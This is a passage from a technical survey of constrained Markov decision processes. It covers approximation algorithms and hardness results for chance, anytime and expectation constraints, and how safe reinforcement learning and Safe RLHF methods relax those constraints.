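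Gan and Mandal's 2026 algorithm for problems with limits on expected future cost uses a related idea. It gives each state a pair of targets, one for future reward and one for future cost. At each step, it uses the current pair to compute the action probabilities and a new pair for each combination of action and next state. The agent therefore has to remember only the current pair instead of the full history.

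### Two layers of rounding

The artificial budgets and the promised cost $F$ could each take exponentially many values. McMahan rounds the budgets up to multiples of a unit $\ell$, and rounds $F$ up to a multiple of $\ell$ after each next state. Rounding $F$ only at the end would not help, because the table would still need a column for every exact intermediate value.

Rounding costs up could make an affordable choice look too expensive. To avoid this, the planner compares the rounded cost with $b + (S+1)\ell$ instead of $b$. This allowance keeps every feasible choice available but also admits some choices that exceed the budget by up to $(S+1)\ell$ at each step. Over $H$ steps the excess is at most $H(S+1)\ell$, and rounding up the initial budget adds at most another $\ell$. The total is at most $\varepsilon$ if

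$$\ell = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1}.$$

For 10 states, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rounding unit is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 in the linear program. The linear program's unit does not have to shrink as the number of states grows, because the program does not round again when it divides a budget among the next states.

The algorithm doesn't round rewards and keeps every feasible choice available, so the policy it finds earns at least as much as the best feasible deterministic policy. That policy exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$. If the algorithm reports that no policy is feasible, the report is correct. McMahan adds that the algorithm can also produce randomised policies by replacing each choice of an action or a budget with a small linear program.

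Under a chance constraint, the algorithm relaxes both the budget and the probability:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B + \varepsilon\Big] \le \delta + \varepsilon.$$

The planner rounds the running total, so the budget needs slack. It also rounds the artificial budgets, which are now probabilities, so the probability needs slack too. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is small for a ten-litre tank, but added to $\delta = 0.05$ it allows the van to exceed its budget on 15% of trips.

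For a single chance constraint, a planner can keep $\delta$ exact by combining two of the earlier methods. It rounds the costs down, adds their running total to the state and treats overspending as a cost of 1. The constraint is then a limit on an expected cost, so the planner can apply McMahan's 2024 scheme to the larger set of states. The resulting policy is deterministic, exceeds $B + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible deterministic policy. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the costs and rewards are not too large.

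### How long it takes

The bound on the running time of McMahan's 2025 algorithm is

$$O\Big(H^{6m+1}\,S^{4m+2}\,A\,\frac{R^{3m}}{\varepsilon^{3m}}\Big).$$

The table below applies it to the small problem with 10 states, 10 steps, 2 actions, a cost range of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors.

| Constraints | Operations in the 2025 bound | Variables in the rounded linear program |
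|---|---|---|
| One almost-sure | $2\times10^{16}$ | $2\times10^{5}$ |
| Two almost-sure | $2\times10^{29}$ | $2\times10^{8}$ |
| One chance | $2\times10^{34}$ | $2\times10^{5}$ |

At a billion operations per second, $2\times10^{16}$ operations take almost eight months, and $2\times10^{29}$ take more than six trillion years. The two columns can't be compared directly, because solving a linear program takes many operations per variable. Still, ordinary software can handle a few hundred thousand variables when each constraint involves only a few of them, as the flow equations do here, though two hundred million variables would be much harder.

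The figure for a chance constraint is higher because $S$ in the bound is then the number of enlarged states. There are about 10,000 of these, and the bound raises that number to the sixth power. The bound is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every enlarged state can lead to every other. In this problem, an action can lead to at most ten enlarged states, and accounting for this reduces the estimate to about $3\times10^{15}$ operations.

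More specialised algorithms are also faster. For anytime constraints, McMahan and Zhu's bound is about $2\times10^{9}$ operations with one constraint and $2\times10^{15}$ with two, and their algorithm returns deterministic policies too. The 2025 algorithm is most useful for problems these methods do not cover, such as finding a deterministic policy under several limits on averages.

### Continuous states

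McMahan extends the algorithm to states that are real numbers in an interval, such as the charge of a battery. The reward, the cost and the transition probabilities must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that each changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. The planner rounds the state to a grid and runs the same algorithm on the grid points. Rounding the state also affects the reward, so the policy may now earn up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best feasible policy, as well as exceeding the budget by up to $\varepsilon$.

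This extension covers any fixed combination of expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints. For the last two, the grid must be finer if some transitions have very small probabilities. The extension does not cover chance constraints, because their penalty for exceeding the budget jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget and so is not Lipschitz continuous.

The theorem's formula for the grid spacing seems to be missing a factor of $H$. The formula keeps the error from each step below $\varepsilon/2$, but these errors add up over all $H$ steps in the lemma it relies on, so the grid has to be $H$ times finer. The running time is still polynomial with this correction. With 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an interval of length 1, rewards and costs of at most 1 and all three Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the number of grid points rises from 600 to 6,000. The bound for one expectation constraint is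 then about $10^{33}$ operations.

### "Provably inapproximable" and approximable

McMahan's 2024 statement that chance constraints are "provably inapproximable" applies only to algorithms that must return a feasible policy. The 2025 algorithm may return a policy that slightly violates the constraints, so the two results are compatible.

The 2025 paper also claims several firsts, including the first proof that policies under chance constraints can be approximated in polynomial time. It says that chance constraints "still lack any polynomial-time, even approximate, algorithms" and that Xu and Mannor's methods do not give polynomial-time solutions. The statement about Xu and Mannor's methods is true if costs can be exponentially large, but McMahan's theorem assumes that costs are polynomially bounded. Under that assumption, Xu and Mannor's rounding algorithm also runs in polynomial time, and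 it solves the feasibility problem with slack only in the target.

There were other partial results before 2025. Randour and colleagues showed in 2014 how to test several chance constraints on discounted costs, except in cases within $\varepsilon$ of the limits, but they did not try to maximise a reward. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, the costs and the precision, and exponential only in the number of constraints. The 2019 scheme by Khonji, Jasour and Williams, which McMahan cites, covers chance constraints when the horizon is constant. Another algorithm from 2014 handles constraints of different kinds in pseudo-polynomial time, for journeys with both a worst-case and an average time limit.

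The claim is therefore too broad for a single chance constraint with randomised policies. The 2011 paper included the linear program, the rounding and a remark that they could be combined, but it did not state and prove a guarantee for the reward. The combination relaxes less than the 2025 algorithm because it leaves $\delta$ unchanged. The claim is better supported for deterministic policies under several expectation constraints, which none of these earlier results covers. The 2025 paper also provides one method for many combinations of constraints that researchers had previously studied separately.

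### The knapsack experiment

The February 2025 version of the paper includes one experiment, on the knapsack problem. McMahan compared the new algorithm with a textbook knapsack FPTAS and a heuristic that learns a function for setting the artificial budgets. The heuristic was the fastest and the FPTAS the slowest. All three found high-value loads. The FPTAS always stayed within the weight limit, the new algorithm almost always did, and the heuristic exceeded it most.

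The paper describes these results only in words, without giving the number of items, the number of trials, the value of $\varepsilon$ or the size of the overruns. The main text of the ICML version, published that July, omits the experiment. The knapsack problem also doesn't test most of what is new in the algorithm. Each action leads to a single next state, so the planner never has to divide a budget among branches. The problem has only one constraint, which an empty bag always satisfies. There is therefore little evidence of how the algorithm performs on problems with random outcomes or several constraints.

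### Tightening the budget in advance

A planner who cannot accept any overrun can run the algorithm with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$, as in the stricter variant that McMahan and Zhu tested. The reward is then at least the best achievable with that smaller budget, but this can be much lower than the best achievable with $B$.

Suppose a delivery pays 100 euros and always burns exactly 10 litres of fuel, and the van may exceed its fuel budget of 10 litres on at most 5% of days. The planner can accept the delivery every day. If the planner tightens the budget to 9.99 litres, every delivery exceeds it, so the planner can accept one on only 5% of days, and average daily pay drops from 100 euros to 5.

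Tightening the budgets can also leave no feasible policy. In any plan for the six original crossings, the litres and euros used add up to exactly 10, so none fits two budgets of 4.99, which add up to 9.98. If tightening always worked, a planner could use it to find feasible policies for two anytime constraints in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

Tightening the allowed probability is often less costly. Suppose the best policy overspends on 5% of trips, which is the limit, and a more cautious one overspends on 1%. If the planner lowers the limit to 4%, the van can follow the best policy on three-quarters of trips and the cautious one on the rest, choosing at random before it leaves. It then overspends on $0.75\times5\% + 0.25\times1\% = 4\%$ of trips and loses only a quarter of the difference in reward between the two policies. In general, if the cautious policy overspends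 with probability $\delta_0$, lowering the limit from $\delta$ to $\delta - \rho$ costs at most a fraction

$$\frac{\rho}{\delta - \delta_0}$$

of that difference, provided that $\rho \le \delta - \delta_0$. The loss is therefore small if some reasonably good policy is well within the limit. There is no similar formula for tightening the budget, because a reduction of 0.01 litres can turn every trip into an overrun.

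When the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, Lu and Yi round the budget down and the costs up, so any policy that passes the rounded test also satisfies the real constraint if the estimates are correct. They also reduce $\delta$ to allow for errors in the estimates. Even with perfect estimates, the rounded test can reject a feasible policy whose total cost often falls just below the budget. If no policy passes, their algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" because a feasible policy may still exist.

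The method was tested on a battery in a standard model of a small electricity network, where total overloads of the power lines had to stay below a set limit with at least 85% probability. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 samples, it found the best policy in its search class every time. The more cautious policies it chose with smaller samples earned about 0.3% less.

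## Problems that stay hard when small violations are allowed

The algorithms in the previous section take polynomial time only if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs are not too large. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, or the costs are far larger than the budget, planning can be NP-hard even when small violations are allowed. Allowing small violations also doesn't help with a newer kind of constraint that limits future cost, if the policy has no memory.

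### One constraint for every town

The Hamiltonian path problem is to decide whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a route that visits every town exactly once. It is NP-complete, like the Hamiltonian cycle problem, in which the route must also return to its starting town. McMahan turns the path problem into a CMDP in which the states are towns, the actions are roads, and a separate constraint for each town checks whether the agent has visited it.

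Suppose a van starts in town A. One-way roads lead from A to B, C and D, and another leads from B to C. The van makes four stops, including the start. It may stay in a town, which counts as another stop there. Each stop adds 1 to that town's cost, and every town has a budget of 1. A feasible policy therefore has to visit each of the four towns exactly once.

No route on this map does so, because the van can reach D only from A and can't leave D. If a road opens from C to D, the van can drive from A to B, then C, then D.

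| Route | Stops in A | Stops in B | Stops in C | Stops in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A, D, D, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B, C, D (with the new road) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Allowing an extra half stop in each town makes no difference, because the van makes a whole number of stops and exceeding the budget of one means stopping at least twice. An algorithm that kept every cost to at most 1.5 whenever a feasible policy existed would therefore find a Hamiltonian path.

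If the slack is 3 instead, each stop can cost 4 and each budget can be 4. A second stop then brings the cost to 8, above the relaxed limit of 7. McMahan suggests shrinking the budget to cancel the slack, but this could leave no feasible policy even when a Hamiltonian path exists. An algorithm could then correctly report that the constraints are infeasible. Raising the cost of each stop avoids this problem.

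These costs have only one digit, unlike the numbers in hard instances of the partition problem. The planning tables are large because they must record which towns the van has visited. A map with 20 towns has about a million possible sets of visited towns, and a map with 60 has about $10^{18}$.

McMahan states the result for any number of constraints that grows at least as fast as some fixed root of the problem's size, such as the cube root. Attaching states that the van never reaches makes a problem larger without adding constraints, and the Hamiltonian path inside it stays just as hard to find. The result does not cover a number of constraints that grows only logarithmically. A map with $\log_2 n$ towns has only $n$ sets of visited towns, so a computer can check them all.

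McMahan's proof shows that the running time cannot be polynomial in the number of constraints unless P = NP. This is weaker than the stated conclusion that the 2025 algorithm's dependence on that number is unavoidable. For the earlier problem with 10 states and 10 steps, each extra constraint multiplies the algorithm's bound by $10^{13}$, but the proof doesn't rule out a running time that only doubles with each constraint.

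### Which policies and constraints the proof covers

The short printed proof does not specify the kind of policy or constraint. Nothing in the process is random, so a deterministic policy always follows the same route. The version with a budget of one stop per town therefore works for deterministic policies under expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints, and under chance constraints if the allowed probability plus the slack is below 1.

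Randomised policies do not help under almost-sure or anytime constraints, but under expectation constraints the linear program still finds the best randomised policy quickly, without any slack. On the map without the new road, the van could choose B, C or D at random each morning, drive there and stay for the remaining three stops. It would average exactly one stop in every town but never visit more than two towns in a day.

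Chance constraints limit how often the van may make more than one stop in a town. Under this policy, it does so in B on a third of days, and the same is true of C and D. If no Hamiltonian path exists, every trip breaks at least one town's limit, so the probabilities of breaking the limits add up to at least 1. With $n$ towns, the hardness proof therefore covers randomised policies if the allowed probability plus the slack is below $1/n$ for each town. For 100 towns, that sum must be below 1%, so the proof does not cover randomised policies when the allowed probability is 5%.

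A planner might limit the probability of missing each town rather than the average number of stops there. The planner then needs a marker for each town, as with separate limits on unsafe zones, and this can require exponentially many states. Randour and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a policy can reach each of several targets with at least a given probability. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the policy must reach every target with probability one. It can be solved in polynomial time if the targets are nested, as when a van has to reach a region, a city in that region and a street in that city. These results concern exact probabilities, so they don't show whether allowing slack would make the problem easier.

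### Costs far larger than the budget

McMahan and Zhu's algorithm for anytime constraints can let the cost exceed the budget by either a fixed amount, such as half a litre, or a fixed percentage. With a fixed amount, it runs in polynomial time if the largest cost is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. With a percentage, it does so if the largest cost is at most a polynomial multiple of the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that some limit on the largest cost is necessary, even with a single constraint.

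For a fixed overrun, the proof uses the ordinary knapsack problem with whole-number weights and a whole-number budget. An overrun of half a litre then allows no new loads, and multiplying all the weights and the budget by a large enough constant gives the same result for a larger overrun. Matching the best feasible reward is therefore as hard as it is when no overrun is allowed.

It is more useful to set the allowed overrun as a percentage of the budget. If no delivery has a negative cost, the planner can ignore any delivery that costs more than the whole budget, because the van can never accept it. With sixty deliveries and an allowed overrun of 10%, the planner can round each remaining cost down to a multiple of 1/600 of the budget. It then has to track only about 600 running totals, even if the costs have thirty digits.

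Negative costs can make the budget tiny compared with the costs. McMahan and Zhu use this in a reduction from the partition problem. For the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, the van starts with 1 litre of fuel and buys 10 more for 10 euros. It then accepts or refuses each of six deliveries, which burn 6, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 2 litres and pay 1 euro per litre burned. The budget is the initial 1 litre, so the fuel burned minus the fuel bought must never exceed it.

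Suppose the planner allows a 50% overrun, which raises the limit to 1.5 litres. Every set of deliveries burns an even number of litres, and the van bought an even number, so the difference is also even and can be at most 0. The van's net pay in euros equals this difference, so it can at best break even, which requires accepting deliveries that burn exactly 10 litres. The deliveries that burn 6 and 4 litres meet this requirement, and their matching numbers, 3 and 2, form one half of an even split.

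If the list were 4, 4 and 2, the deliveries would burn 8, 8 and 4 litres. No combination of these adds up to 10 litres, so the van would lose at least 2 euros. We could therefore use an algorithm that earned at least the best feasible reward while staying within the relaxed limit to tell whether the numbers split evenly. The same result holds for an allowed overrun of 100% or more if we multiply the fuel amounts by a constant and keep the budget at 1 litre.

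In the printed proof, the van may also skip the fuel purchase, so it could refuse every delivery, burn no fuel and break even whether or not the numbers split evenly. Making the purchase compulsory, as above, fixes the proof.

With one constraint, the example is hard only because the payments also have many digits. If they were small, McMahan's 2024 scheme could find a nearly best policy without any overrun. With two constraints, the problem is hard whatever the payments are. Suppose the van receives 10 litres and 10 euros before the six mountain crossings, and each crossing uses twice its number in litres or euros. The budgets are 1 litre and 1 euro, relaxed to 1.5 of each. The van's net use of litres and its net use of euros are both even and add up to 0, so both can stay within 1.5 only if both are 0. Finding any policy within the relaxed limits is then as hard as splitting the numbers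 into two groups with equal sums.

Randour and colleagues found that the problem is similarly hard for discounted costs. It is NP-hard with one constraint and PSPACE-hard in general, even if an algorithm may leave cases within $\varepsilon$ of the budget undecided. The hard one-constraint cases must involve very large numbers or a very small $\varepsilon$, because their algorithm for one constraint runs in pseudo-polynomial time.

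### How natural the excluded cases are

McMahan and Zhu call it "very natural" to assume that no cost is much larger than the budget, since a vehicle can't use more fuel than its tank holds. This reasoning is convincing when all costs are positive. When some are negative, it depends on whether the budget equals the tank's capacity. In the example above, the budget is only the litre that the van started with, and the van later buys and burns much more. If it had started with a full tank, it could not have taken on another 10 litres.

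Money is a more plausible source of such cases. A trading company with 1,000 euros in the bank might buy and sell goods worth a million euros each week. If its account must never be overdrawn, its budget is 1,000 euros and its largest cost is a thousand times that. The theorem still guarantees polynomial time at this ratio, because only ratios with many digits produce the hard cases. But with one constraint, the bound on the running time grows with the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 1,000 multiplies the bound by a million.

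How hard the problem is also depends on when the planner measures the budget. If the van's day began just after the fuel purchase, its budget would be 11 litres and a 10% overrun would be 1.1 litres. The same deliveries would then be easy to plan approximately, even if all the numbers had thirty digits. The planner could always set the slack in proportion to the largest cost, but that may allow too large an overrun. For the trading company, 1% of the largest cost is 10,000 euros, ten times its bank balance.

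### Limits on expected future cost

Gan and Mandal study a constraint that applies again at every point of the process. In addition to robots near people, they give the example of an online service that has to meet reliability targets. The operator should avoid congested states in which it expects too many future failures, even if the expected number was acceptable at the start. In their subprocess-constrained decision processes, the planner solves

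$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(s_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}(h) \le \theta(s_t) \;\text{ for every reachable history } h,$$

where $s_t$ is the last state of $h$. $V_r^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward, $V_c^\pi(h)$ is the expected discounted cost from that point on, and $\theta$ sets a limit for each state. An anytime constraint, by contrast, limits the cost that the agent has already incurred.

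The three-state example described earlier has two starting states, $s_1$ with a limit of 0 and $s_2$ with a limit of 1. Both lead to $s_3$, which also has a limit of 1. In $s_3$, action $b$ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action $a$ brings neither. A stationary policy that chooses $b$ with probability $p$ has an expected future cost of $\gamma p$ from $s_1$, so $p$ must be 0. Knowing the step number does not help, because the process always reaches $s_3$ at the same step. A policy that remembers the starting state can choose $a$ after $s_1$ and $b$ after $s_2$, which earns $\gamma/2$ on average.

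Allowing small constraint violations hardly helps the stationary policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed violation of 0.01, it can earn at most 0.01, compared with 0.45 for the policy with memory.

### A gap version of 3-SAT

Finding the best stationary policy is also hard. Gan and Mandal prove that for every discount factor there are positive constants $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ such that it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy that earns within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible stationary policy and exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. Unlike the earlier hardness result based on Hamiltonian cycles, this one also applies when the policy may randomise.

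Gan and Mandal use a reduction from gap 3-SAT, which guarantees that either some assignment satisfies every clause or no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $\beta$ of them. An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT would not be enough, because the best assignment for a formula with a million clauses might satisfy all but one. A reward for each satisfied clause would then differ from the maximum by only one part in a million, and a small constant error would hide the difference. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that telling the two cases of gap 3-SAT apart is NP-hard for any constant $\beta$ between 7/8 and 1. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, since a clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values.

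The decision process goes through four stages:

1. It picks a clause at random, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_4$".
2. The agent chooses one of the three parts of the clause, or gives up and earns nothing.
3. If the agent chose a part without a "not", such as $x_1$, it receives a reward of $\gamma$ and a cost of $\gamma$. A part with a "not" brings neither.
4. The process moves to a state for the chosen variable. There, one action means "true" and brings nothing, and the other means "false" and brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1.

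At stage 3, the limit for a part without a "not" is $\gamma$. The agent has already used all of it, so it must choose "true" at stage 4. After a part with a "not", it must choose "false" to earn anything. In both cases, a correct choice is worth $\gamma$ at stage 3.

A stationary policy must act the same way in the state for $x_1$ whichever clause led there. Its choices therefore give each variable a single value, and it earns the full reward for every clause only if those values satisfy the formula. A policy with memory can treat $x_1$ as true for one clause and false for another. It can earn the full reward even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so this construction does not show that the problem is hard for policies with memory.

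With slack, a policy can also choose "false" with a small probability after a part without a "not". That probability can be at most $\eta = \delta/\gamma$. Gan and Mandal count a variable as true if the policy chooses "false" with probability at most $\eta$, and as false otherwise. If no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $\beta$ of the clauses, every stationary policy within the slack earns at most

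$$(\beta+\eta)\,\gamma^3,$$

whereas a satisfiable formula allows a stationary policy to earn $\gamma^3$ without any slack. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the slack is 0.045 and the two values are about 0.693 and 0.729. An algorithm with an error of 0.018 would tell them apart.

All the rewards and costs are 0, $\gamma$ or 1, and the process ends within four steps, so the problem is hard even without large numbers or long horizons. Each state can occur at only one step, so policies that also depend on the step number are just as hard to optimise.

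### Value-set iteration

Gan and Mandal can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if the policy may depend on its whole history and each constraint may be violated slightly. Their method, value-set iteration, comes from game theory, where players' incentives have to hold after every history. For each state $s$, it computes the set $\mathcal{V}^*(s)$ of all pairs of expected reward and cost that a feasible policy can achieve from $s$.

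In the three-state example, a policy that chooses $b$ in $s_3$ with probability $p$ achieves the pair $(p, p)$, so the set contains every such pair from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. One step earlier, discounting scales these pairs to range from $(0,0)$ to $(\gamma,\gamma)$. The limit of 1 in $s_2$ allows them all, but the limit of 0 in $s_1$ allows only $(0,0)$.

The agent can then act by remembering one target pair. If it starts in $s_2$ with the target $(\gamma,\gamma)$, its target in $s_3$ becomes $(1,1)$ and it chooses $b$. If it starts in $s_1$, its target in $s_3$ is $(0,0)$ and it chooses $a$. As long as each target is in the set for the current state, the agent can continue without breaking a later limit.

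Most processes can return to the same state, so the planner cannot simply work backwards from the end. It starts with sets that are certainly too large and updates them repeatedly:

$$\Phi(\mathcal{V})(s) = \Big\{ v = \mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\big[(r(s,a),\,c(s,a)) + \gamma\, w(a,s')\big] \;:\; w(a,s') \in \mathcal{V}(s'),\; v_2 \le \theta(s) \Big\}.$$

Here $w(a,s')$ is the pair that the agent aims for after taking action $a$ and reaching $s'$, and $v_2$ is the cost in the pair $v$. The average is over both the policy's random choice of action and the next state. Each update removes pairs that the agent cannot achieve using the current sets, and the sets shrink towards $\mathcal{V}^*$.

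Ordinary value iteration reaches the right answer from any starting point because each update reduces the error by a factor of $\gamma$. Here, the limits on future cost can prevent convergence from some starting points. If every set starts empty, every set stays empty, even when a feasible policy exists. Starting from sets that are too large avoids this problem.

The exact sets are polygons, and their number of sides may grow exponentially. Gan and Mandal therefore expand each polygon slightly and keep only the shape spanned by the points of a grid with spacing

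$$\xi = (1-\gamma)\min\{\epsilon,\, \delta/2\}.$$

Every change now removes at least one grid point, so the process stops after a limited number of rounds. Linear programs determine which points to keep and later convert the agent's current target into action probabilities. The resulting policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible policy and exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. If the starting state's set becomes empty, no policy satisfies the original limits. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the problem size, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

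The grid can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, it has about four million points per state. A second cost function would add another dimension and raise this to about eight billion. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of cost functions, and Gan and Mandal leave more scalable methods to future work.

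The published code uses mixed integer programs to search for the corners of each polygon instead of checking every grid point. These programs can take exponential time, so the polynomial bound applies only to the version that checks the whole grid. Gan and Mandal demonstrate the code on one problem with 4 states and 5 actions, where the sets stopped changing after 37 rounds. They do not report running times or tests on larger problems.

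## What the results rule out for safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn by trial and error. The hardness results still apply, because a planner who knows the probabilities can simulate the environment and let the agent learn in the simulation. A learning method that always found a safe policy quickly would therefore solve the planner's problem too.

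If a constraint limits the probability that a total cost exceeds its budget, no polynomial-time method can return an exactly feasible policy on every instance that has one, unless P = NP. The same is true if the agent has two conflicting budgets that it must never exceed. Making random choices during learning doesn't solve this problem, because a fast method that found a feasible policy at least half the time on every such instance would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP, which most complexity theorists also consider unlikely.

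These results do not rule out methods that work well on typical instances, exceed the constraints slightly, or only check a given policy. They also do not rule out a method that sometimes reports that it has found no policy. But if such a method is fast and never returns an infeasible policy, it must fail on infinitely many instances that have a feasible one. Otherwise a programmer could store the answers to the finitely many exceptions in a table and solve every instance quickly.

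Most methods in use avoid the hard problem by changing the constraint.

### Limits on average cost

Most safe reinforcement learning limits the expected total cost. A linear program can do this exactly for a small set of states, but robots and language models have far too many states. Engineers instead represent the policy by a neural network and improve it in small steps. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses each step using local approximations of the reward and the constraint. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise

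$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - \lambda\,(c - d)\big],$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. The penalty rate $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Both approaches give up control over rare runs with very high cost. They also lose the linear program's guarantee of finding the best policy, because training can stop at a policy that no small change would improve.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to limit the probability that a robot ever enters an unsafe state. This is the tractable kind of chance constraint, because assigning a cost of 1 to each failed run turns it into a limit on the average cost. But learning tended to stall with this cost, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They therefore assigned a cost to every unsafe step instead and limited the expected number of such steps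 to $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number, so the new constraint implies the original one.

The substitute constraint can be much stricter than the original. The humanoid robot chooses an action 50 times a second in ten-second runs. If each failure left it in an unsafe state for one second, the failure would count 50 times, and a 5% limit on failures would become a 0.1% limit.

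In practice they also discounted later costs, which weakens the guarantee. With 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, their formula guarantees only a failure probability of at most about $30\delta$. They give a stricter limit that would restore the original guarantee.

Mestres and colleagues trained the humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. In the squatting task, their method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than a Lagrangian method and earned about the same reward. Ordinary training with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose that penalty in advance. The policies trained in simulation also worked on the real robots.

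Their theory guarantees that, with high probability, the policy stays close to the limit throughout training if it starts out safe. If it starts out unsafe, the violation shrinks towards the same level. The experiments used fewer simulated runs and larger steps than the theory requires, as the paper acknowledges. The theory also assumes that each update can reduce any violation fast enough. Without estimation errors, this condition is

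$$\|\nabla V_1(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\alpha\beta\, V_1(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $V_1$ is the amount by which the policy violates the constraint, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive settings of the algorithm. The condition fails at an unsafe policy that no small change makes safer, because the gradient is zero there but the violation is not. On an NP-hard problem, some instances must contain traps like this, or regions that small steps take extremely long to leave, unless P = NP.

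### Constraints in training language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. One model predicts how helpful a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, and another predicts how harmful it is. Training then solves

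$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d,$$

while keeping the language model close to its starting point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrangian penalty that it adjusts during training.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful responses. Suppose a cost above 0 means a response is harmful, and the limit $d$ is also 0. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit even though one response in ten is harmful.

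The hardness results do not explain why Safe RLHF limits the average cost of responses instead of the share that are harmful. RLHF usually treats a whole response as one step, so the cost model can score each response once it is complete. If each response above the threshold had a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0, the average cost would equal the share of harmful responses. Language models also sample their responses, which avoids the knapsack problem that deterministic policies face. The hard version of the problem would arise if costs added up over several steps and the limit applied to the probability of a high total.

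Safe RLHF also can't guarantee that a trained model meets even the limit on average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a guarantee with a method called HC-RLHF. They first train the model under a stricter constraint, in which the estimated average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. They then test the finished model on $m$ prompts that they kept out of training, and compute the upper confidence bound

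$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs in the test, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

Here $\delta$ is the probability of approving a model whose average cost is too high, not the probability of a harmful response. With 1,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for the model in the example above would be about −0.65, so the model would pass.

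In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit, and every model passed the test. Thirty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, so they only just support the 10% target. In a second experiment, which trained a larger model once under each of five limits, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

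Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Their method, RAD, compares the trained model with the model from which training started. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big[Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\theta}(q)\big]_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

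where the plus sign means that only improvements count, and the weights $w$ determine which part of the distribution matters most. Weighting the worst cases corresponds to conditional value-at-risk. Putting all the weight on one quantile comes closest to a chance constraint, because limiting the probability of exceeding a budget is equivalent to limiting a quantile, which Geng and Xie call the value at risk. Since the integral ignores any quantiles that get worse, the constraint guarantees a lower risk only if those losses are small enough.

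The researchers tested RAD on a model with three billion parameters. The cost model from training judged which responses were safe, and the figures are averages over three training runs:

| Training method | Share of safe responses |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, one quantile | 88% |
| RAD, worst cases | 97% |

The version closest to a chance constraint did worst of the RAD versions shown and varied most between runs. The version that weighted the worst cases produced safe responses most often but was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, another language model judged this second version's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

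Other methods enforce the constraint differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates a response.

### Bounds on the probability of overspending

A planner can keep the limit on probability but replace the exact probability with an upper bound that is easier to compute. Every policy the planner accepts is then safe, but it also rejects some safe policies.

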